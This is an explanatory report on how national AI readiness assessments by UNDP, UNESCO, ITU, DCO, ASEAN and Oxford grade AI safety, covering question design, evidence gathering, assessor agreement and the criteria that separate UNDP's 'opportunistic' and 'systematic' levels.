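# Scoring national AI safety readiness: how levels are assigned and what separates "opportunistic" from "systematic"

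## What national AI readiness assessments measure and where safety fits in

A national AI readiness assessment is a structured study of how prepared a country is to use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Governments usually carry out these assessments with help from an international organisation. The assessors describe the country's strategy, laws, skills, data and computing capacity, and often grade each area. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has supported more than two dozen such studies since 2024. UNDP (2023) introduced its method and defined AI readiness as the degree to which a government is prepared to gain from AI and reduce its risks, both when it promotes an AI economy and when it uses AI in its own services. Safety falls under the risk part of this definition.

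Guatemala's 2025 assessment is a typical case. According to the Joint SDG Fund's *Guatemala Advances Toward Inclusive and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Presidential Commission for Open and Electronic Government led the work with UNDP's support. The fund, which finances joint programmes of UN agencies, paid for it. Ten specialists met for a day of discussion, and the next day 56 people from 35 institutions, including public bodies, banks, technology firms and universities, took part in a national workshop. UNDP's method combines such consultations with data analysis, and Guatemala scored 2.0 out of 5 in the first results. The government plans to use the findings to write a national AI strategy, which the country does not yet have.

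Most governments seem to want an assessment to help them prepare an AI strategy. In Montenegro, the European Union paid for the assessment, and the Ministry of Public Administration is to base the country's first AI strategy on it, according to UNDP's *Montenegro presents its first AI Readiness Assessment Report for the Public Administration*. A government that already has a strategy can use an assessment to check its progress. In both cases, the ministry that receives the grade has often helped produce it, and readers of a published level should bear that in mind.

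### One country or many

A readiness index is a set of comparable scores for many countries, usually computed from existing data. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. For its latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators. They grouped the indicators into 14 dimensions, and the dimensions into six main subject areas called pillars. Each country receives a score out of 100 and a rank. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) gives the Philippines 57.76 points and 49th place, against a global average of 41.40. Those figures come from the December 2025 version, which Oxford Insights replaced a month later.

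An index makes countries easy to compare, but its makers assess each one from outside. Iida and colleagues ranked China 8th, up from 23rd the year before, but still think the rank is too low, because the Chinese government discloses little about its initiatives and outsiders have poor access to data on deployment. Assessors working inside a country can ask officials about practice that no public dataset records. Their results are harder to compare, however, because different people answer in each country and may judge the same situation more or less generously. UNDP accepts this limit, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), which draws on 26 completed assessments, gives no ranking or aggregate readiness score.

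UNDP also runs the Digital Development Compass, which is easy to confuse with its AI assessment because both use the same five level names. The Compass covers digital development in general. UNDP's *Methodology* describes how staff compute the scores from 145 public datasets, including the Oxford Insights index. A country can therefore have one UNDP level for digital development and a different one for AI, so a reader who sees "systematic" in a strategy paper should check which assessment it came from.

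### The five levels and where graded levels come from

A level is one step on a graded scale; UNDP's own words for it are "phase" and "stage". The shortest definitions of UNDP's five are in Otsuka (2023), in *Digital Readiness Assessment*, a set of slides on the general digital assessment that UNDP offers alongside its AI tool. In paraphrase they run:

- Basic: the country lacks foundations, particularly infrastructure and digital skills.
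- Opportunistic: the country is advancing in selected areas without a coordinated strategy.
- Systematic: the country is advancing in key areas that it has identified as priorities.
- Differentiating: the country has clear strengths and has the foundations in place.
- Transformational: the country is advancing in all areas on the basis of an integrated strategy.

These lines are about digital transformation, and none of them mentions harm. UNDP carried the names over to AI unchanged, as the UN Innovation Network's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment (AIRA) 2024* shows for Bhutan. An assessor who wants to grade safety therefore has to work out what each level means for safety. Otsuka also describes the digital assessment as a tool for learning, expressly not for accountability or rendering judgement, but the scale's results now appear in national strategies and press releases.

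Scales of this type go back to software engineering. In the late 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted a way to tell which contractors could reliably deliver software. Watts Humphrey and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a five-level scale, which the institute published in 1991 as the Capability Maturity Model. At the lowest level, "initial", work was ad hoc, and a project's success depended on whether it happened to have capable people. At "repeatable", managers planned and tracked projects well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar job. At "defined", the whole organisation followed one documented process, which each project adapted to its needs. At the fourth level the organisation also measured the process, and at the fifth it used those measurements to steadily improve it.

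The model graded how an organisation worked, not the quality of its latest product. A country's safety maturity can be understood in the same way, as how far its arrangements for preventing, finding and responding to harm from AI are established and consistently applied. If one careful official insists on testing a welfare chatbot before launch, that is an ad hoc measure, a safeguard that one project or office adopts while no rule requires it elsewhere. It may well disappear when the official changes jobs.

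The analogy with the Capability Maturity Model is limited, because an organisation reached a level of that model only by meeting all the requirements for it, so one weak area could hold it back. In UNDP's assessment, a country's overall level can be higher than its level in a weak area. Guatemala is opportunistic overall, even though the assessors put its regulation and ethics at basic.

A closer match for UNDP's five names comes from Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, which had already used the same words in the same order to grade how companies handle data and analytics. Gartner has a separate scale for AI, on which the second of five levels is "active", and this has caused some confusion. GovTech Bhutan's *National AI Strategy 2025* (2025) sets out to close the gaps that UNDP's assessment found, but it rates the country's current maturity as "active" on Gartner's AI scale.

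### From AIRA to AILA

UNDP designed its AI Readiness Assessment (AIRA) with Oxford Insights. As first outlined in January 2023, it was a survey that officials completed during a workshop to evaluate their own government. By April, the method had expanded to surveys, interviews with key informants and workshops with civil servants, according to UNDP's *Are countries ready for AI?* (2023). The three original pillars were government as a user of AI, government as an enabler of AI, and ethical AI. UNDP has described ethics as a pillar that cuts across the other two, guided by UNESCO's norms.

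In 2024 UNDP launched the tool under a new name, the Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA), but at first kept the same three pillars. Digital Watch's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* reports that Montenegro's 2024 assessment uses them. Viet Nam's does too, and UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025) presents it as a study of government as user, ecosystem enabler and "ethical guardian".

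Under the old arrangement, safety was one of twelve dimensions in the Vietnamese assessment. BDE's *ASEAN AI Transition Innovation Framework*, a Thai government publication that summarises the assessment, lists four dimensions for each of three pillars. Government as user covers vision, technology, data and skills. Government as enabler covers data, infrastructure, innovation and skills. Ethical AI covers accountability, inclusivity, safety and transparency.

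The current pillars are organized by subject instead of role. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment* page lists them as AI Ecosystem (data, talent, infrastructure and sustainability), AI for Government (the use of AI in public services and policymaking), and AI Regulation & Ethics (legal frameworks, ethical standards and trust mechanisms). Guatemala's assessment uses these pillars.

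The change makes it harder to compare countries. UNDP used to count adapting regulatory frameworks as part of government's role as enabler, but it now puts regulation in the same pillar as ethics. A 2024 score for "ethical AI" and a 2025 score for "regulation and ethics" therefore measure different things, and a difference between them is weak evidence of which country protects people better.

UNDP has revised its idea of readiness. In its 2026 report, it argues that readiness is no longer only a matter of preparation once AI has entered public systems through procurement, vendors' platforms and sector programmes. From then on, an assessment should identify where risks and dependencies are emerging. This makes safety more central to readiness assessments, at least on paper.

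### The other main instruments

UNESCO has the closest counterpart to AILA. Its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, which called for a tool to help countries assess how ready they were to carry it out. UNESCO published that tool, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology*, in 2023. An independent consultant or research organisation works through questions in five dimensions (legal, social, economic, scientific and technological) with a team drawn from government, academia, civil society and business, then writes a country report with a roadmap. UNESCO says the methodology does not aim to rank countries. Consultations for India's report, launched in 2026, involved more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

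The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is still developing its framework. Its interim report, *AI Ready* (2026), lists six factors (open data, research, deployment, standards, open source and sandboxes for experiments) and 13 more detailed dimensions. Users of a pilot toolkit evaluate themselves and receive a gap analysis with recommendations.

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body whose members include Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Pakistan, uses a more mechanical method. Its *AI Readiness Assessment Guide* has 39 questions, each with five possible answers worth one to five points. A weighted average places the country at one of five levels: aware, active, operational, systemic and influencer. DCO's "systemic", its fourth level, is likely to be confused with UNDP's "systematic", which is the third level on UNDP's scale.

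The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) sets out its own assessment method in an annex to its Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, with pillars, criteria, a scoring mechanism and a typology of readiness (ASEAN, 2025). According to OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, the roadmap has three levels of AI policy maturity, and member states can assign themselves to one.

The instruments differ in the form of their results and in where a reader has to look for safety.

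| Instrument | Form of the result | Where safety sits |
|---|---|---|
| AILA, UNDP | Scores out of 5, five levels and a narrative report | Regulation & Ethics pillar |
| Readiness Assessment Methodology, UNESCO | Narrative report and roadmap | Mainly the legal dimension, which includes online safety and redress |
| Government AI Readiness Index, Iida and colleagues | Score out of 100 and a rank | Governance and resilience pillars |
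| AI readiness framework, ITU | Narrative analysis of gaps, with recommendations | Mainly the standards factor, which covers trust and compliance |
| AI-REAL Toolkit, Digital Cooperation Organization | Score from 1 to 5 and five levels | Pillar on strategy, policies and regulations |
| Responsible AI Roadmap, ASEAN | Three levels, with a scoring mechanism | Actions on risk mitigation and monitoring |

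UNDP, UNESCO, Oxford Insights, ITU and DCO all assess safety as part of a larger subject. A country's overall level can therefore be much higher than its level for safety. Someone who needs the safety level has to look at the results for the relevant dimension or at the individual answers, if the government has published them.

### What "safety" means in these assessments

In national AI readiness assessments, "safety" mostly means protecting people from harm by AI systems already in use. UNDP has made trust and safety a core part of AILA's Regulation & Ethics pillar. Assessors consider whether a country has the tools, safeguards, accountability measures and capabilities to anticipate and respond to risks.

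UNDP's *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme* illustrates the harms in question with submissions that UNDP collected in early 2025 from practitioners in 60 countries. Misinformation was the largest theme (26 per cent), followed by gaps in governance (23 per cent) and the effects of AI that works badly in languages with little digital text (14 per cent). Child safety, financial fraud, bias, cybercrime and deepfakes each accounted for less than a tenth. These figures reflect respondents' concerns rather than how often each harm occurs.

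UNDP treats the safeguards that developers build into their models as a separate layer, necessary but insufficient. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent message in English may still give a patient bad advice in a language it handles poorly, and someone in the country has to notice and correct it. *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on UNDP's work with eleven countries and territories, reports that many of the most consequential decisions are made in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software update cycles, outside any policy framework. A government with a respectable AI law could still buy a system under a contract that gives it no right to inspect the system or switch it off.

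Whether an advanced model pursues goals its developers never intended is a different question, which researchers investigate by testing and studying the model itself. A workshop of civil servants in Podgorica or Guatemala City cannot answer it, and a country could reach UNDP's third level for safety without employing anyone able to run such tests. The resilience pillar of the Oxford Insights index, in which Iida and colleagues include whether a government monitors and prepares for new risks to national safety and security as AI spreads, probably comes closest to the subject. But it grades the government's preparations rather than the models' behaviour.

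## Choosing the safety questions and gathering the evidence

### Deciding which harms and systems to cover

Before writing any questions, an assessor has to decide which harms and which AI systems the safety level will cover. Otherwise, one team member may be thinking of deepfake fraud and another of a faulty benefits system, and they will answer "are there safeguards?" differently even if they know the same facts.

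*The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford, has the most careful definitions. The centre developed the metric over two years, consulting more than 200 experts and running three deployments in participating countries. It defines its terms before listing any indicators. It distinguishes attacks that criminals carry out using AI from weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as training data that an attacker has tampered with. It puts disinformation, deepfakes and large-scale exploitation of data in a separate group of "broader" risks, since national cybersecurity strategies may not cover them.

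A definition built around security leaves out harm that involves no attacker, such as a chatbot's bad advice in a language it handles poorly. The submissions that UNDP collected in 2025 can suggest what else to ask about, because the concerns differed by region. African contributors stressed that models work poorly in languages with little digital text. Contributors from Asia and the Pacific raised financial fraud and harm to migrants. Those from Latin America and the Caribbean were more worried about fraud and deepfakes.

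A team that borrows its list of harms from abroad may miss the ones that matter in its own country. UNDP's *Closing the AI equity gap* similarly criticizes companies in developed countries that design risk frameworks without fully accounting for conditions elsewhere. It is better to start with local records, such as police reports of fraud, complaints to an ombudsman or consumer agency, and press coverage.

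The team also has to decide which AI systems to count. A government may build a system, buy one, or acquire one without noticing when a supplier updates its software. Staff may use public chatbots on their own initiative. In Montenegro, according to Digital Watch, individual use of tools like ChatGPT made up most of the government's limited use of AI. An assessor who counted only official projects there would have found very little. GCSCC includes this kind of unapproved use, which it calls "shadow AI", among the risks organisations should be able to identify and address.

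A short written statement of scope is enough, such as "This assessment covers AI systems that ministries and public hospitals use in decisions about individuals, whether the systems were built, bought or added by an update. It considers harm from wrong decisions, unsafe advice, fraud or leaks of personal data." Readers then know that the final level does not cover, for example, deepfakes in an election campaign.

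### The safety questions already in use

An assessor rarely has to write every question from scratch, but the existing instruments cover different parts of the subject. For the safety part of AILA, UNDP names five broad headings: tooling, safeguards, accountability measures, infrastructure and capabilities. In question form, with wording that is illustrative and not UNDP's, some of them might become:

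- What can public bodies use to test an AI system before and after launch?
- Who is answerable when a system causes harm?
- Does the regulator have staff who could investigate?

Montenegro's assessors, working under the older "ethical AI" pillar, examined ways to challenge an algorithmic decision and ethics audits, and found both underdeveloped. So an AILA can cover redress for people who have been harmed. But the five headings leave a lot to the assessor, who could write something under each without asking whether anyone reports incidents.

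The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is more specific, and mostly asks about documents and institutions. It asks whether a country has policies and regulations for the ethical and secure adoption of AI, how far the government has established an ethical AI framework, and whether a government body is responsible for oversight and enforcement. Each question has five possible answers, which range roughly from nothing, through a draft and a published text, to arrangements that the government enforces and keeps up to date. Only the top answer on the ethical framework requires every AI system to be evaluated for fairness, safety and compliance before release.

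DCO's guide describes each answer twice, and the two descriptions do not always match. For the third answer on the ethical framework, the main text requires a published framework with initial accountability mechanisms, including audits for bias. The explanatory note requires only that the government has published the framework. A country with a framework and no audits could receive a two or a three, depending on which description the assessor follows.

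ASEAN covers the controls themselves in more detail. Its 40 criteria include whether any mechanism monitors how well the AI industry carries out responsible AI measures, whether there are risk assessment processes such as AI impact assessments, and whether someone regularly evaluates AI systems after launch and deals with any problems. ASEAN also gives a reason for every criterion, a practice worth copying. The one on monitoring, for instance, came from participants in a consultative workshop. The criteria are weaker on who must have each control. Many refer to "the public/private sector" and accept measures that an organisation has imposed on itself. Read literally, they would allow a "yes" for the whole country on the basis of one bank's voluntary impact assessment, although that is only an ad hoc measure.

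UNESCO has the best questions on purchasing and redress. Its assessors ask whether a public body needs special approval before it buys an AI system, and whether the national strategy requires an impact assessment before deployment in certain domains. They also ask whether a law or policy provides for monitoring, redress and remedy when AI causes harm, and whether regulators or courts can use that law or policy to demand information about a system's inner workings. Assessors answer with a written explanation and links to the documents rather than choosing from graded options, so their answers are more detailed than DCO's but harder to convert into a level.

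GCSCC covers incidents most fully. Its 59 indicators are statements that should hold in a well-prepared country. For example, national plans for incident response should cover the AI risks the country has identified, victims of AI-enabled crime should have effective ways to report it to law enforcement, and organisations should have procurement processes to ensure the quality and security of the AI products they use. Some of the remaining indicators are much weaker because they require only that somebody has considered a matter, which the minutes of a single meeting could prove.

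| Subject | Digital Cooperation Organization, five questions on policy, governance and ethics | ASEAN | UNESCO, legal questions | GCSCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before purchase or release | In the top answer on the ethical framework | Impact assessments, in either sector | Approval before purchase; impact assessment | Procurement checks on quality and security |
| Local testing of imported models | No separate question | No separate question | No separate question | No separate indicator |
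| Incident reporting | Not covered | Monitoring only | Monitoring only | Covered in detail |
| Redress for an injured person | Liability of producers, as advice only | Not covered | Covered | Reporting, but no remedy |

The most serious gap is local testing of imported models, since most countries that commission these assessments will mainly use models that foreign companies trained. UNESCO's closest question, in its economic dimension, is about whether the AI services that companies buy tend to be domestic or imported. A rule requiring approval before purchase does not help if nobody in the country can test the models. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) argues that this is common. Assurance, which means assessing how trustworthy an AI system is and communicating the result, has developed mainly in advanced economies. An assessor can fill the gap by asking who tested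 each important system in the country, in which languages, and on what cases.

The question about redress in most instruments is also too narrow. UNDP notes that technology companies tend to give users in their home markets and in major economies more power to appeal decisions. A citizen might therefore be able to contest a ministry's automated decision but have no practical way to contest a foreign platform's, so an assessor should ask about both.

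### Rules, practice and outcomes

Even a well-chosen question can be asked at different depths. UNESCO's question about approval before purchase is a good example, because an assessor can turn it into three:

- Rule: must a public body obtain approval before it buys an AI system?
- Practice: of the AI systems that public bodies bought last year, how many had approval?
- Outcome: have AI systems harmed fewer people since the requirement began?

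A lawyer who knows the country's procurement law can usually answer the question about the rule in a day, and anyone who doubts the answer can look up the text. Answering the question about practice requires a list of purchases, a sample of the files and permission to read them. This probably takes several weeks, mostly spent waiting for permission. If no list exists, the assessor can't give a percentage, but the lack of a list is itself important evidence about safety.

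The question about outcomes takes much more work to answer, because it needs comparable counts of harm from before and after the rule, and some reason to think that the rule made the difference. Complaints alone are not enough, because their number can change for other reasons. If a government opens a telephone line for complaints about AI and the number rises from 40 a year to 200, the systems may have become more harmful, or people may have learned where to complain. A measure that does not depend on complaints would be more reliable. For example, the government could re-examine a random 500 automated benefit decisions each year. If it found 30 wrong in the first year and 15 in the third, the error rate would have fallen from 6 to 3 per cent. Few assessments have the time or money to do this themselves, so they need data that already exist.

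The instruments therefore tend to assess rules more than practice. ASEAN says that grading the effectiveness of a national AI policy would be subjective, so it asks whether the policy has clear objectives, milestones, roles and responsibilities. Two assessors will probably agree on whether a policy has these features, but a policy can have all of them and still change nothing. ASEAN does separate rules from practice in one place, where it asks whether businesses have principles for responsible AI and then whether they implement them.

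To get evidence of outcomes with little effort, UNESCO follows most of its questions about a law or policy by asking whether anyone has assessed its efficacy and requesting a link to the study. This works well where an audit office or university has done the research, but elsewhere the answer is "no" and the assessor still doesn't know whether the law protects anyone.

A few of GCSCC's indicators measure what people do, such as whether the general population follows safe practices. Another indicator is whether internet users trust government and commercial services that use AI. High trust does not necessarily mean that these services are safe. Partnership on AI reports that trust in AI varies across countries from over-reliance to scepticism, so high trust may only mean that people have not yet noticed the errors.

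Questions about rules also miss the informal decisions that civil servants make without clear guidance, which UNDP counts among the most consequential. An assessor with a limited budget should probably ask about the rule for every item, check practice for the four or five most important safeguards, and look at outcomes only where somebody already collects the data.

### Collecting the evidence

UNDP's *AI in Eurasia*, a set of slides on its regional work, lists four methods for an AILA: desk research, surveys, interviews and validation workshops. ITU's *Uganda national AI landscape assessment* similarly uses a desk review, a baseline survey and a stakeholder consultation, and adds benchmarking against other countries. Each method can establish only some things, so they are not interchangeable.

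Desk research means reading laws, budgets, tender notices and earlier reports. It can establish that a rule exists, when it came into force and whether it has funding, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone follows the rule. It should come before the interviews, so that the team doesn't waste one asking an official for the date of a decree. UNESCO encourages teams to fill in many of the figures in advance from public datasets and to look for local data when a dataset omits the country.

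Surveys can show how common something is. If 30 of 40 ministries reply and 6 of those have a named person responsible for AI risks, the assessor can report 6 out of 30 and should add that 10 ministries did not answer. But respondents interpret the questions for themselves, and a survey of opinions shows only what people think.

Interviews are better at showing what happens in practice. In Viet Nam, the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development conducted more than 30 interviews with central and local government agencies, AI businesses and experts for a UNDP-funded report. According to People's Army Newspaper's *Report flags gaps in Vietnam's AI push in public sector*, the institute found that 87 per cent of public-sector projects with AI lay dormant, which no law or strategy would have shown. However, interviews alone cannot establish a percentage, and the reliability of such a figure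 depends on the list of projects used to calculate it.

Workshops bring together people who rarely meet, so they are good for finding gaps between institutions. For example, a workshop may quickly reveal that the health ministry and the digital agency each believe the other tests medical AI. But workshops are poor for verifying claims, because participants don't bring their files.

Guatemala held its consultation in September 2025, starting with a meeting of ten experts, followed by a national workshop of 56 people. The experts discussed how the government uses AI, the skills and infrastructure that surround it, and the rules, safeguards and ethical considerations that responsible use requires. At the workshop, according to the Joint SDG Fund, participants spoke from their own experience of using and governing technology. This order is sensible because the experts can identify likely problems,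 and the larger group can then say whether those problems exist in their own institutions.

Even with six hours of uninterrupted discussion, the 56 participants would have had little more than six minutes each, and safety was only part of the agenda. The consultation was probably most useful for findings about coordination, such as the isolation of the country's AI projects, which people from 35 institutions can notice by comparing their work. The assessors rated regulation and ethics as "basic" because Guatemala lacked clear regulatory and governance frameworks, which desk research alone could have established. The fund names the participants only by sector, so a reader cannot tell whether a court, the police or a consumer body took part.

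Some questions will remain unanswered. UNESCO accepts this and asks teams to gather at least enough information to cover every category. ASEAN gives half the available points on many criteria when the evidence is inconclusive, so a country can earn credit for safeguards that nobody could confirm. It is safer to record such an item as "not verified" and list the documents that would settle it.

### How the choice of respondents affects the answers

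Under UNDP's original method, officials evaluated their own government, and self-assessment remains common. Officials know things an outsider would need months to discover, but they also have an interest in the result. A minister who launched an AI strategy last year will want a good grade for it, while a department that hopes for a donor's money may prefer a bad one. Scores can therefore be biased up or down, and an assessor should find out what the ministry intends to do with the result.

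DCO's guide makes the problem worse by suggesting the national AI agency or technology ministry as a source for all five of its questions on policy, governance and ethics. One of those questions is whether the country has a competent body to oversee AI, and in many countries the agency answering would be that body.

UNESCO reduces this risk by using independent consultants, although they still depend on the government for access. Its plan includes securing high-level political support so that the team can work with government agencies unimpeded, and going back to senior officials when some data are hard to get. This support is useful, but a junior civil servant who knows that the minister backs the project may hesitate to describe a failure.

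The choice of participants can bias the results even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose 56 people rate how well public bodies check AI systems before buying them, and every official answers 3 out of 5 while everyone else answers 2. The average is 2.7 if 40 of the participants are officials but 2.3 if only 16 are, even though the checks they are rating are the same.

Organisers tend to invite people who work on AI, who mostly see it from the supplier's or manager's side. The Digital Cooperation Organization recommends a focus group of government officials, technical experts, representatives of key industries, and specialists in ethics and governance. UNESCO's national team is similarly broad. Neither organisation lists people harmed by AI systems, or the ombudsmen and police officers who hear from them. A legal aid lawyer who has tried to overturn an automated decision can probably say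 more about redress than a group of software developers can.

Some precautions take little effort. The team can collect individual ratings before any discussion, so that the most senior person does not influence the others. It can interview junior staff without their managers present and put the same question to people with opposing interests, such as a supplier and the office that pays it. It should also publish the list of participating institutions, so that readers can judge who is missing.

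### Checking the findings

Validation is usually a workshop where people outside the team read and correct a draft. UNESCO's plan includes an optional meeting halfway through for the national team to discuss what is still missing, and a final workshop to present the draft report to a broader group. Participants are good at catching factual errors, such as a law that parliament has since amended. They are less reliable on ratings, because a ministry that dislikes its rating may argue until the team softens the wording. The team should therefore change a rating only when given new evidence, and record the change.

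As a second check, before anyone outside sees the draft, two assessors can rate the same items independently, using the same evidence, and then compare their answers. For example, they might each decide whether ten safeguards are in place.

| Safeguard | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public bodies must assess risks before using AI | No | No |
| 2. The government keeps a list of its AI systems | No | No |
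| 3. A decree requires approval before purchase | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Public bodies obtain that approval in practice | Yes | No |
| 5. Someone tests imported models in local languages | No | No |
| 6. Contracts let the government switch a system off | No | No |
| 7. Staff have somewhere to report AI failures | No | Yes |
| 8. A public body records AI incidents | No | No |
| 9. An injured person can obtain a remedy | No | No |
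| 10. Someone measures harm from AI every year | No | No |

The assessors agree on eight items out of ten, so their raw agreement is 80 per cent. But both of them answered "no" to most items, and two people who do that will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>:

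κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Each assessor answered "yes" to 2 items and "no" to 8. If they had assigned those answers at random, both would say "yes" to a given item with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would say "no" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so the assessors' agreement is much weaker than it appears from the 80 per cent figure.

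Kappa is unstable with so few items. If assessor B had answered "no" to item 7, kappa would have jumped to 0.62. A team should therefore report the number of items with the result and, if it can, calculate kappa over a longer list. Weighted kappa is more suitable for graded answers like DCO's, because it treats a one-step difference as less serious than a three-step difference.

The disagreements are usually more useful than the number. On item 7, assessor B counted the ordinary IT help desk, while A looked for a channel meant for AI. Unclear wording caused this disagreement, and the team can fix it by stating which channels count. On item 4, A accepted an official's assurance, while B asked for the purchase files and found that most public bodies had skipped the approval. The team needs a rule about evidence, such as requiring a sample of records for every answer about practice.

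High agreement does not show that the answers are right. If B had also taken the official's word on item 4, the assessors would have agreed on nine items and kappa would have risen to 0.74, but both would have been wrong about whether public bodies follow the decree.

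## What separates an opportunistic level from a systematic one

Two assessors can agree on which safeguards exist and who follows them, but they still have to decide which level those facts amount to. In UNDP's general definitions, as Otsuka gives them, an opportunistic country is advancing in selected areas without a coordinated strategy, while a systematic country is advancing in key areas it has identified as priorities.

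Countries at both levels are further ahead in some areas than in others, but for different reasons. At the opportunistic level, an area may be ahead because an official there took an interest or a donor offered money, whereas at the systematic level it is ahead because the government decided that it mattered most. For example, a country is opportunistic if three ministries test their chatbots because their IT managers happen to care about errors. A country is systematic if it decides that AI mistakes do the most damage in hospitals and benefits offices and requires tests there, even if nobody checks the AI that its tourist board uses.

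The definitions give little help with harder cases, such as a rule that few offices follow. In these cases, an assessor needs descriptors, which are written descriptions of what a country looks like at each level. AILA's descriptors for safety would be best, but UNDP's public account of the trust and safety element names its five headings, such as "safeguards", without describing what they look like at each level. If UNDP's downloadable methodology note contains safety descriptors, an assessor should use those instead of the general ones below.

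Assessors placed ethical AI in Montenegro at the opportunistic level, and Digital Watch describes the ethical frameworks there as nascent, with minimal institutional support for safety. They placed the government's own use of AI at the systematic level because its efforts, although at an early stage, were coordinated. Montenegro had no national AI strategy at the time, so coordination seems to count for more than a formal strategy. Guatemala's overall level was opportunistic, and the Joint SDG Fund describes its efforts to use AI as isolated, with no coordinated, nationwide implementation.

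### The descriptors for digital development

UNDP's *Digital Development Compass* has much more detailed descriptors. They cover digital development in general, not AI safety, and UNDP does not intend the Compass as an evaluative tool or an index. They still show what UNDP means by its level names when it applies them to laws and institutions. The table paraphrases five of them and includes the levels on either side of "opportunistic" and "systematic".

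| Subject | Basic | Opportunistic | Systematic | Differentiating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and strategy | No strategy or senior support; isolated projects | Scattered support; no national framework | Formal but underdeveloped plan; moderate priority | Inclusive vision; some shared adoption |
| Regulation | Only non-digital laws apply | Digital laws still developing | Substantive laws; weak enforcement | Substantive laws; strong enforcement |
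| Emerging technologies | Not a policy matter | Uniform regulation; no impact assessment | Discussion of the need to regulate impact | Active promotion of growth; updates |
| Cybersecurity | No cybercrime law; unprotected infrastructure | Law in development; search for resources | Law in force; limited enforcement | Budget support; growing practice |
| Standards of responsibility | No awareness of ethical standards | Awareness; limited action | Minimum compliance, as an external constraint | Accountability, transparency and privacy by design |

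In most rows, a country moves from opportunistic to systematic by making informal efforts formal. For example, scattered support becomes a plan, and a draft law becomes law. The row on standards of responsibility comes from the economy pillar, so it is mainly about businesses that provide digital services. In that row, businesses go from being aware of ethical standards to meeting their minimum requirements.

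The third level, systematic, is more modest than its name suggests. Laws are in place but weakly enforced, the plan is underdeveloped, and for government as a whole, UNDP expects only limited funds. A hospital in a systematic country might therefore face no consequences for years if it ignored the rule on testing AI.

In the row on emerging technologies, a country can be systematic merely by discussing the need to regulate the impact of technology, even if it has no rule on AI. An opportunistic country does have regulation, but UNDP's label for that level, "regulate & forget", suggests why it comes lower. Such a country applies the same rules to every technology and never examines their effects, so discussing the effects is an advance. Read literally, though, the row would put a country where parliament has debated AI above one that has a crude but binding AI law. Assessors should not rely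 on this row as a guide to safety, because debates don't protect anyone.

### The features that change between the levels

Seven features help distinguish the two levels. UNDP and other organisations state some of them. The rest are inferences from the levels' intended meanings, and an assessor who uses those should identify them as inferences.

| Feature | Opportunistic | Systematic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
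| Coverage | One project or office | All comparable systems in the priority areas | Otsuka states "priority areas"; "all comparable" is an inference |
| Common written standard | None, or a draft | An adopted text | UNDP states it for digital laws, Digital Cooperation Organization for AI |
| Responsible body | Scattered support | A named body with a mandate | Digital Cooperation Organization states it; UNDP does so only for data protection |
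| Funding | Offices look for money | Some money, often too little | UNDP states it for digital government and cybersecurity |
| Repeatability | Depends on particular people | Survives a change of staff | Inference |
| Records | Scattered or missing | Files show which systems passed a check | Inference |
| Reporting and correcting harm | No fixed route | A route exists, though it may be slow | Inference; GCSCC covers reporting without assigning a level |

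Coverage is the most important feature, and it depends on which systems the assessor treats as comparable. Two systems are comparable if they could harm people in the same way. A chatbot that explains tax rules and one that explains pension rules both tell people what they are entitled to, so a country that tests only one has a gap in coverage. A model that forecasts river levels belongs in a different group. The assessor should also count systems that ministries bought or received in a software update.

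A written standard is only useful if two offices that follow it would do roughly the same thing. "AI should be safe and fair" is too vague, because one office could satisfy it with a week of testing and another with a paragraph in a press release. A usable standard specifies which systems it covers, what the office has to check, who signs the result and what happens if the system fails. It can be short, and it doesn't have to be a law.

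ASEAN has the most demanding criteria for the responsible body. It treats the existence of a national AI agency as insufficient and also assesses whether the agency has a clear mandate, bureaucratic legitimacy and a budget. GCSCC similarly looks for a coordinated structure that gives accountable bodies clear roles. A committee that meets twice a year and has no staff would probably not qualify, but a data protection authority might if its mandate expressly includes AI.

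The sources require little funding at the third level. In the Compass, an opportunistic country is still looking for resources for cybersecurity, and budget support appears only at the differentiating level. DCO mentions budget allocations for AI policy only in its fourth answer. It would be unfair to hold a country at the opportunistic level because its safety office has little money, but someone has to be paid to do the work, so one permanent post or one budget line is a sensible minimum.

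Repeatability, an idea from the Capability Maturity Model, is easy to test. The assessor finds an office where the person in charge of AI has changed in the past two years and asks whether the successor carried out the same checks. If the successor has never heard of them, the earlier work was ad hoc, however good it was.

Records matter mainly because the assessor cannot verify coverage or repeatability without them. If a country tests all its systems but keeps no files, the assessor has only the officials' word for it. A simple list of systems with the date of each test, the tester's name and the result would be enough.

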